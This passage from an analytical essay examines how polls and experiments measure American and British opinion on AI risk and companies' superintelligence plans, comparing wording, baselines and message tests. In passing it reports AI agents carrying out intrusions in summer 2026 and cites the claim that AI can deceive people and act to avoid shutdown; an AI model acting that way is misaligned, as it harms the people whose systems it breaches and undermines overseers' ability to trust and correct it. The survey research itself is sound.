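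Gallup and Bentley University found a similar but milder turn. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The timing of this rise fits better than Pew's figures with the explanation that companies' open talk of superintelligence increased concern. But a yearly survey can't show in which month opinion turned, and concern in 2026 was no higher than in 2023, before the companies changed their tone. Adults under 30 again differed from the public as a whole. Their share rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, so their views began to worsen at least a year earlier.

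### Why the polls disagree

Pollsters disagree partly because they took their baselines in different months. YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, and the share answering negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% at the end of June. It was 46% in spring 2026. A comparison with that spring therefore shows a rise if it starts in April 2025, but not if it starts at the end of June.

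| Question | March or April 2025 | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: more harm than good in daily life | 44% | Not asked | 55% (March) |
| YouGov: negative effects on society | 41% | 47% | 46% (March–April) |
| YouGov: concerned about human extinction | 37% | 43% | 45% (March–April) |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Not asked | 50% | 52% (June) |

Both YouGov series with a June baseline, and Pew's, show little or no rise after June. Quinnipiac's 11-point increase is measured from April, so some of it may also have come before the essay, though it is unlikely that all of it did, because YouGov's measure rose by only 5 points over the whole period. Pew also found no increase between August 2024 and June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with YouGov's spring rise, so different baselines can't fully explain why the polls differ.

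The answer options matter at least as much. Quinnipiac gives people no middle option, while Gallup lets them say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. Less than two weeks after Quinnipiac's March interviews, YouGov asked about AI's effects on people's own lives. Only 28% expected negative effects, about half of Quinnipiac's 55%, because another 28% chose "neither positive nor negative" and 12% were not sure. Quinnipiac's respondents have to pick a side even if they have no firm view, so a slight souring of opinion can look like a large shift from one answer to the other.

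Even two polls by the same firm can give different impressions. In early March 2026, an Economist/YouGov poll (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones. Three weeks later, YouGov's own survey found 46% negative and 31% positive. The gap in positive answers probably reflects the different answer options rather than a change in opinion. The first poll offered "equally positive and negative", which 27% chose, and the second offered "neither positive nor negative", which 17% chose.

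The risk of mistaking differences between polls for a change in opinion is greatest with questions about pace, because so many pollsters ask one. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Fox News poll from January 2026 in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. The figure was 63% in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026). The steady rise across these figures depends on how the polls treated people who were unsure. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents were "not sure", whereas YouGov's three substantive answers add up to 100%. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's February figure to 75%, which is higher than YouGov's figure for May.

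In October, after a month of prominent warnings, 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was moving "too fast", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). That figure is within the range of earlier polls that year. The preference for a slower pace was also common before the essay. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that in a poll that May, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs. The question made the alternative unattractive, since the only other option was speed "even at the price of mistakes".

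### What else happened

Talk of superintelligence that began in June 2025 can't explain a rise in concern that was over by then, but a later rise could have had many causes. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) set Quinnipiac's increase beside the $650 billion that four technology companies planned to spend. The two did happen together, but several other things that people might reasonably have minded more happened at the same time.

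Job fears are the best-documented alternative explanation for the rise in concern. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, a larger increase than in expected harm. Pew found 64% expecting fewer jobs in August 2024 and 71% in June 2026, and Gallup found 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. At YouGov, the share of workers expecting AI to cut jobs in their own industry rose from 31% in June 2025 to 41% the next spring, while fear of extinction barely moved. The worker figures are less certain because only about half of respondents were employed. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on a single day in April 2026. Those cuts may have influenced Pew's June survey but came too late to affect Quinnipiac's in March.

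Disputes over data centers reached a critical point in February and March 2026, when a majority came to oppose the centers. A Quinnipiac poll conducted during that period found that 65% opposed having an AI data center in their community and 24% supported it. Electricity costs were the most common objection, cited by 72% of opponents, compared with 64% for water use and 41% for noise. In another poll cited by RealClearPolling, 29% called higher electricity costs their biggest concern, while 21% chose job losses.

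Harm to teenagers became a prominent subject in August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his suicide. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 83% of adults were already concerned that AI would make the youngest generation less able to think for themselves.

The intrusions by AI agents in July 2026 came after the Pew, YouGov and Quinnipiac polls in the table. They probably also came too late to affect Gallup's poll, since Semafor was reporting the results by the end of that month. The intrusions therefore can't explain any of the earlier rises in concern, but they make the autumn polls much harder to interpret.

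All these events could have added to public concern, but other changes, such as growing use of AI, could have reduced it. The share of people who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% between Quinnipiac's polls, and in YouGov's 2025 polling, those who used AI at least weekly were much more positive about it than others. Flat results such as Pew's are consistent with companies' talk of their ambitions having frightened some people while familiarity reassured others, but not with a large effect that nothing offset.

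### The autumn of 2026

Dramatic news about AI does not seem to readily increase the share of people who expect it to cause harm in their own lives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, put that share at 53%, against 55% in March, despite the summer's break-ins and, in September, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Any change of less than about 4 or 5 points could be chance, so the share may have risen slightly, but not by much.

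The same poll found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. YouGov's figure in the spring was 45%, but the difference does not establish that concern rose. "Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end", and 18% of YouGov's respondents were not sure. Quinnipiac had no earlier figure of its own for comparison. Asked which worried them more, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, even after a summer of stories about such agents.

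Fear of extinction did rise, but only among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The two polls were more than three years apart, so the rise could have come before or after the companies' talk of superintelligence. The message alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because conservatives could also hear Altman, Zuckerberg and the advocates. Liberals and conservatives may have heard different parts of what was said, or trusted different speakers. Trump had embraced the companies' plans from his second day in office and was dismissing fears of extinction, which could have reassured his supporters and worried his opponents.

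The partisan split was similar for broader risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked than in the United States. People in those countries could read the same essay and letter, which suggests that the companies' words alone don't determine how worried people are. However, this compares levels of concern, not changes over time, and the countries may have differed just as much before 2025. Newspapers outside the United States may also have given Altman and Zuckerberg much less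 space.

Britain is a closer match because it shares a language with the companies and much of the news coverage about them. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) describes a sudden 10-point rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov asked a different question from Pew, but concern rose in both countries in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the extinction warnings.

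YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported another increase in September 2026 and began with that week's "series of warnings". Britons had no part in Trump's quarrel over AI policy and did not pay American electricity bills, so neither is a likely cause. But the attack on Hugging Face was also news in Britain. Pollsters tend to ask about AI when it is in the headlines, so increases after warnings are more likely to be noticed than increases in quiet months. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The British increases of 2023 and September 2026 both followed warnings, but neither tests whether the summer of 2025 made a difference.

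## What people say about companies building superintelligence

Most tracking polls ask about AI in general, so respondents may be thinking of chatbots or layoffs when they answer. A few pollsters have asked about superintelligence, the goal that Altman and Zuckerberg announced. They found majorities against it, but what people were rejecting depends a good deal on the question asked.

### Majorities against building it

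The Future of Life Institute published the most detailed of these surveys in October 2025, the month it launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted the poll for the institute, questioning 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description respondents read. The description defined "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Its examples included designing better AI systems and planning that could outmaneuver human organizations in business or war.

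Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description ended with proponents' promises of "enormous benefits" and critics' warnings of "extreme risks."

Bryson Gillette classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. That figure combines 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with about 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they wanted development to follow normal business processes or go as fast as possible.

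The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the 64% as a "strong consensus". Both groups think nobody should build superhuman AI yet, but they disagree about whether anyone ever should. The larger group's position is hard to distinguish from the plan in Altman's essay, which also puts solving the alignment problem first. Those respondents haven't rejected the goal of building superhuman AI, though they may doubt that the companies will solve alignment first.

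Two-thirds of respondents (67%) also called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same of creating abundance. The same share, 66%, called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it. Surprisingly, 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some of them may have thought extinction too far-fetched to count. Others were probably confused by the double negative, which is a reason not to rely on small differences between the items.

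The institute stressed that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. Among those who did best on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who did worst. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had followed the safety debate would have had an advantage. The result may partly mean that people who had come across the warnings were more opposed to superhuman AI, though it can't show whether the warnings persuaded them or they sought out warnings because they were already opposed.

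Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters on the subject again in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the survey this time defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the voters surveyed, 58% opposed companies building such AI and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

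The 64% and 58% figures for opposition aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish a decline. One survey sampled all adults and the other registered voters, and someone who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe could reasonably have answered the 2026 question either way.

The word "companies" may also have affected the answers, since some of the 58% may object more to who is building superintelligence than to superintelligence itself. When the 2025 survey asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, technology companies came fourth, behind government regulators and two kinds of scientific organization.

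### The futures on offer

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that has also tested campaign messages for Democrats, asked people what they would think of the futures that AI developers describe as success, rather than about the risk that superintelligence goes wrong. It polled slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults. Teslo (2026) published the results on November 28 in *Building an unpopular world*.

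| Blue Rose finding | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and 15% were unsure. Teslo, who writes about science and technology, points out that the idea is about as popular as the United States taking over Greenland, which 23% of Americans favored in a Pew poll. She concludes that people are rejecting AI "gone right". She thinks a life without work sounds pleasant until people picture it in detail and sense that they would lose the leverage their labor and their place in institutions now give them. Researchers call this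 loss gradual disempowerment.

This is the best polling evidence that people dislike the goal of building superintelligence itself. People can reject a world run by machines without having heard that the machines might kill everyone, so the companies' product would still be unpopular even if campaigners who warn of extinction persuaded nobody.

The weakness in this evidence is that these may not be the futures the companies envision. Zuckerberg and Altman both predicted that people would go on working, and Suleyman promised to keep humans in charge. A respondent could oppose a world without work and still agree with all of Zuckerberg's 2025 letter. The closest match comes from Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, whom Teslo quotes as expecting nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI,"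 he said. Blue Rose seems to have tested what some people in the industry expect, which is much bleaker than what their chief executives describe publicly.

"A world without work" is also ambiguous, because it could mean freedom from a dull job or the loss of a salary. In another survey, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work, and to say what they would want in that case. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that respondents thought the gains should be broadly and equally shared. Perhaps some of the 65% would mind less if they knew where their income would come from.

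The last two rows of the table don't fit together well. If 58% of respondents would stop AI from advancing and only 45% want no superintelligent agents, then at least 13% would stop its advance without choosing a world free of such agents. A few may have thought that superintelligent agents already existed. More likely, respondents answered each question by how it sounded, as most people do with subjects they haven't thought much about.

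### Whether people believe the leaders' warnings

*Politico* and the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15, 2026, in the week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The survey began the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believed it, while 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important.

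About a quarter of the public thought talk of extinction was a sales pitch, as Serazio and other critics have argued. Roughly another quarter took neither side.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the public was mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll doesn't quite support this, because a person can think Amodei is sincere but mistaken, or fear AI while thinking he is exaggerating to raise money. The title's "terrified" is also too strong. In the poll, 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity and 20% called the risk significant, but 26% called it only moderate and 22% saw little or no risk.

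King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten people in the UK agreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. This finding is about jobs and doesn't directly measure views on superintelligence.

People can distrust the leaders of AI companies and still believe they mean what they say. Two weeks after the *Politico* poll, Quinnipiac University reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. People often believe an admission from someone they wouldn't otherwise trust, because it seems to go against that person's interests.

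Americans already had a low opinion of the companies' motives before that autumn. In a poll of May 13 to 15, 2026, by coincidence also of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Respondents could say yes to as many aims as they liked:

- 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power.
- 78% said they wanted to replace human workers.
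- 71% said they wanted to advance science and medicine.
- 68% said they wanted to make tasks easier for people.

Since 78% said yes to power and 71% to science, at least 49% must have said yes to both. Many people therefore accepted the industry's promises of medical progress but still thought it was seeking power. Among Democrats, 83% said the companies wanted more power, as did 75% of Republicans. If people already thought this in May, a grand announcement about superintelligence may have mainly confirmed their suspicion.

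CBS News polled on AI again in September, the same month as *Politico*. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with *Politico*'s finding that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, though that is a much more severe outcome. Americans in the CBS poll were hopeful about scientific advances and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, while *Politico* found that 48% favored a pause and 31% favored carrying on. This apparent difference may come from the choices each pollster offered.

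### Answers in people's own words

A poll question about whether AI leaders believe their own warnings reminds respondents of those warnings. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, at least when they come first. From March 23 to April 3, 2026, the research firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults to speak their answers into a microphone, beginning with "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?"

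Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) found that the largest group of respondents, 33%, was concerned about AI but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were weak regulation, lost jobs and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Superintelligence was not among them, and the closest comment came from a few respondents who said that even the people building AI didn't seem to feel in control of it.

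Slingshot then named six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked whether people felt strongly about any of them. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions mentioned ethics, privacy, surveillance, and putting profit ahead of the public good. The survey did not ask about Meta, which had done the most to advertise its superintelligence lab. Still, if most Americans couldn't tell OpenAI from its rivals nine months after Altman's essay, few can have had a settled view of it.

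Later questions gave more information and drew stronger reactions. Slingshot quoted an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%, then asked people how this made them feel. Fear or firm opposition was expressed by 48%, who often talked about their own work and households. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of them would have been just as afraid if Slingshot had asked about jobs without quoting the warning.

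Slingshot also quoted Elon Musk calling AI an "existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether people trusted him to manage that risk. Most did not. Several brought up, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. Slingshot held these interviews months before the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation, and more people might have mentioned the contradiction afterwards.

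In short open-ended responses reported in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 10% of voters said they were afraid of AI or called it dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. Another 12% were cautious, 5% mentioned jobs and only 1% mentioned science-fiction fears. Fears about superintelligence would presumably fall in the last group, although some who called AI dangerous may also have had superintelligence in mind.

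The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes dozens of negative comments that voters wrote at the end of a survey, and very few positive ones. One parent wrote that ChatGPT had convinced a teenage daughter to hate her family, though this complaint was about a product the family already had at home, not superintelligence. The institute suggests that multiple-choice questions miss the intensity of the anger in such comments. That is probably true, but people who write comments tend to feel strongly, and the staff did not formally code every answer.

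Superintelligence rarely comes up because the danger stays theoretical to voters as long as they don't see AI's effects in their own lives, according to Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls. Jain, its director of political data, and Yank-Jacobs argue that opinion can change quickly once the danger becomes real. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the subject more important to the public.

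### How wording and sponsors move the results

When people haven't thought much about a subject, the options a pollster offers can change the result more than a year of news does. Four polls on halting AI development show this.

| Poll | What it offered | Chose to stop or pause |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe, as one of several proposals to support or oppose | 64% |
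| Blue Rose, published November 2026 | A button that stops AI from advancing | 58% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |

Bryson Gillette's respondents could support a pause without giving up anything else they supported. Pressing Blue Rose's imaginary button was just as easy, and it didn't require persuading China to press one too. *Politico* made people choose between two sides, so those who only wanted AI to go more slowly had to pick one. Quinnipiac's poll included going more slowly as an option, and 47% of respondents chose it.

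Those last two results are more consistent than they look. If about two in five of Quinnipiac's 47% had picked a pause when given *Politico*'s choice, support for a pause would have risen from 30% to roughly *Politico*'s 48%. This is only a rough check, because the polls used different wording and methods, but it suggests that Americans hadn't changed their minds between mid and late September, and that the CBS summary, slow it but don't stop it, fairly describes the middle of public opinion.

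Another problem is that people tend to agree with whatever reasonable proposal they are shown. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. But the three most popular approaches also included regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, which governments regulate far more lightly than drugs. The institute chose the headline that Americans want pharmaceutical-style oversight, but its data would have supported other headlines too.

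Sponsors influence a poll mainly by choosing the questions and deciding which answers to put first. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, attacks an earlier Blue Rose Research survey on both counts. That survey, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, came out in March 2026, and its last slide shows that it aimed to find which messages about AI increase support for Democrats. One question had people choose between helping workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and helping the companies, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. ITIF reasonably objects that most people will pick the workers and that this reveals little about AI policy.

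ITIF also complains that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful" and buried an almost even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. ITIF is right that choosing which result to lead with was an editorial decision. It is less convincing when it dismisses superintelligence as a science-fiction hypothetical, since several of the world's largest companies were spending heavily to build it. The two results are also compatible, because a person can be optimistic about AI in general and still expect superintelligence to be mostly harmful.

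The survey ended by testing a political advertisement that claimed AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. Because the test came last, it can't have distorted answers to the other questions, but it makes me less confident in how the firm wrote those questions. Blue Rose's November survey on AI utopias is separate, and ITIF's criticisms don't necessarily apply to it. I would still trust the broad direction of its results more than any single percentage.

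Pollsters with no campaign to promote have also found the public cautious about AI, though an advocacy group might inflate the size of the majority. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. This is in line with Blue Rose's survey, in which 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Quinnipiac, whose question did mention a downside, found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

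Changing a question's wording can also make people more favorable to AI. When Slingshot asked about AI in war, the most common reaction was opposition. The firm then told the same respondents that the US military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a pace impossible without it, and a plurality supported that use. People would probably express less opposition to superintelligence if the question emphasized a cure for cancer than if it mentioned extreme risks.

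### Opposition and its causes

Bryson Gillette counts voters who oppose companies building superintelligence the same way whether they have read Zuckerberg's letter and disliked it, have read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, or had never heard of superintelligence until a pollster described it a minute earlier. The open-ended answers suggest that voters of the last kind are common. Their answers come mainly from the pollster's description, along with whatever they already felt about technology companies or had picked up from films.

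People who took the Future of Life Institute's survey first read a description that mentioned both the companies' plans and the critics' warnings, so we can't tell from their answers how much each influenced them.

Bryson Gillette asked people where they got their information about AI. The most common sources were social media, traditional news and science communicators, all of which carry both company announcements and warnings. For guidance on AI safety, people most trusted university researchers and international bodies, while one in five trusted nobody. That trust could make a researcher's warning more persuasive than an executive's promise, but only to people who had heard the warning.

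The timing of the polls also doesn't show whether the companies' announcements caused public opposition, because none of these pollsters asked the same question about building superintelligence both before and after Altman's essay. If a pollster had read Bostrom's definition to Americans in 2014 and asked whether companies should build superintelligence, a majority might well have said no, years before OpenAI or Meta announced that they would.

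## Experiments on messages and messengers

In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, the people who knew most about AI were the most opposed to superhuman AI, but the poll couldn't show whether their knowledge caused the opposition. An experimenter can test this by randomly assigning what people read. Pollsters can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or party, but random assignment also evens out unmeasured ones, such as having a cousin who lost a job to AI.

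### What warnings do to readers

The largest experiment on extinction warnings ran from February to June 2024, about a year before Altman published "The Gentle Singularity". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the results of its three online studies, which had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each group read five headlines, with a few opening lines, about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

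The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first study, about 7% of the scale's range, and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third study, it rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance alone.

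They mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation, as some critics claim. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second study, the catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, but the third study did not reproduce the drop. Participants in the third study also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the finding but objected to Hoes's description of extinction fears as "sci-fi doom". It added that any bias she had would have worked against the result she reported, which is a reason to trust that result.

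The studies have limits as evidence about 2025. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Their first question also mixed up whether AI could cause a disaster with whether it would, which they noticed and tried to fix in the later studies. They didn't vary who gave the warning.

Longer texts can also change some opinions within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. One article compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor for this change was 147,324, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinion had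 shifted than if it hadn't. This is overwhelming evidence of a change, but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. This result is weaker than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain some of the shift. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed views about people losing control of AI, the outcome closest to superintelligence. Hou and colleagues had assigned people to texts at random, so they could have compared these 97 with others who read neutral articles. They used the group only to check that one reading session could change opinions at all, and compared its answers before and after.

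An audience at Harvard also became more worried, on average, after hearing the argument in person. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk there. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people there. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the 89 raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest gave the same answer.

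Because the study had no control group, the rise can't be credited entirely to the argument. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and those who disliked the event may have left without answering the second survey. Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker and had a book to promote, acknowledge the social pressure and the self-selected audience.

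Of the 15 newcomers in this small study, who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. But the newcomers had started with estimates about as high as everyone else's. Although they were hardly typical, having come to a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, they already thought the danger was serious before they knew much of the advocates' case.

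A much earlier experiment, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, asked the blog's readers to judge essays about the dangers of AI. Their concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. Two-thirds did not know who wrote their essay, so the writer's reputation could hardly have influenced them. Blog readers who volunteer for such a test are even less typical than a Harvard audience, but the effect was similar in size to the one Hoes and Gilardi found. A single warning seems to make people somewhat more worried on average, though most people's concern stays about the same.

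### Promises, quotations and rankings

Researchers have studied the companies' side of the comparison much less. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about AI's benefits are not really statements of a company's ambitions, since someone can welcome a new medical use of AI without wanting a company to build superintelligence.

The Institute for Family Studies came closer by showing voters real quotations without the speakers' names. It surveyed almost 6,200 people and published the results in January 2026. In one passage, apparently from "The Gentle Singularity", Altman predicts enormous gains from faster scientific progress; 38% of voters agreed with it and 18% disagreed. Voters split almost evenly, 32% to 31%, on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against "the working man", and 60% agreed with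 Pope Leo's call for AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment.

Altman's optimism, at least in its scientific form, did not repel people who didn't know it was his. The passage leaves out everything in the essay that might have frightened them, including the takeoff, the self-building robots and superintelligence itself. The institute also had a position to defend, having campaigned against federal efforts to block state AI laws. In the same survey, it ran a randomized test that varied a candidate's party and stance on AI. Voters favored candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. That result is useful to a campaign manager, but it doesn't show what had worried the voters.

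Some critics blame the industry's style more than its claims, arguing that words like "think" and "decide" make software seem more capable than it is. To test this in their main experiment, Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of the same articles, one explaining that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 718 people who read one version or the other, the human-like wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 outcomes, and the result for the last was inconclusive. An experiment based on a single reading can't rule out a slow effect from years of such language. But if Altman's essay alarmed anyone, his claims are a more likely cause than his wording.

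Advocates have run their own message tests, mostly to find out what would get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The average message appeared more than 3,500 times, enough for a fairly precise ranking. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

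Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is an ineffective theme for reaching the public. They offer psychological reasons, including that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to care about dangers unlike any in their own lives. Their ranking doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Every participant saw warnings and there was no control group, so even the lowest-ranked theme could have frightened people. The researchers also wanted to find what would make someone sign a petition or contact a representative. A parent might find extinction more terrifying than a chatbot that befriends a child, but have a much better idea of what to ask a politician to do about the chatbot. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a warning can make a disaster seem more possible without making anyone act.

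Blue Rose Research has run far more tests than anyone else, on over 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026, but it measured how much each video increased support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. The example it gives is a promise of guaranteed jobs, health care and housing for people whom AI puts out of work. A viewer could like that offer without being alarmed by AI, and Blue Rose's measure would not distinguish the two reactions.

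### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Admissions against interest are persuasive because listeners consider why someone might make a statement, and discount it if self-interest is reason enough. A car dealer has an incentive to praise a car, but a dealer who advises a customer not to buy it probably knows something is wrong with it.

The table applies this to AI, with invented figures, for a listener who initially thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two.

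| Statement | Chance of hearing it if AI is dangerous | Chance of hearing it if AI is safe | Listener's new estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive reassures | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Executive warns | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Campaigner warns | 99% | 90% | 52% |

The campaigner's warning hardly moves this listener, who expected it whether or not AI was dangerous. The executive's warning moves the listener a long way, but only if the listener believes that executives have something to lose by giving it. If the listener suspects that such warnings help to sell the product, and puts the chance of hearing one at 40% if AI is dangerous and 35% if it isn't, the estimate rises only to 53%. An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary and perhaps valuable stock, so the theory predicts that warnings from such insiders persuade most.

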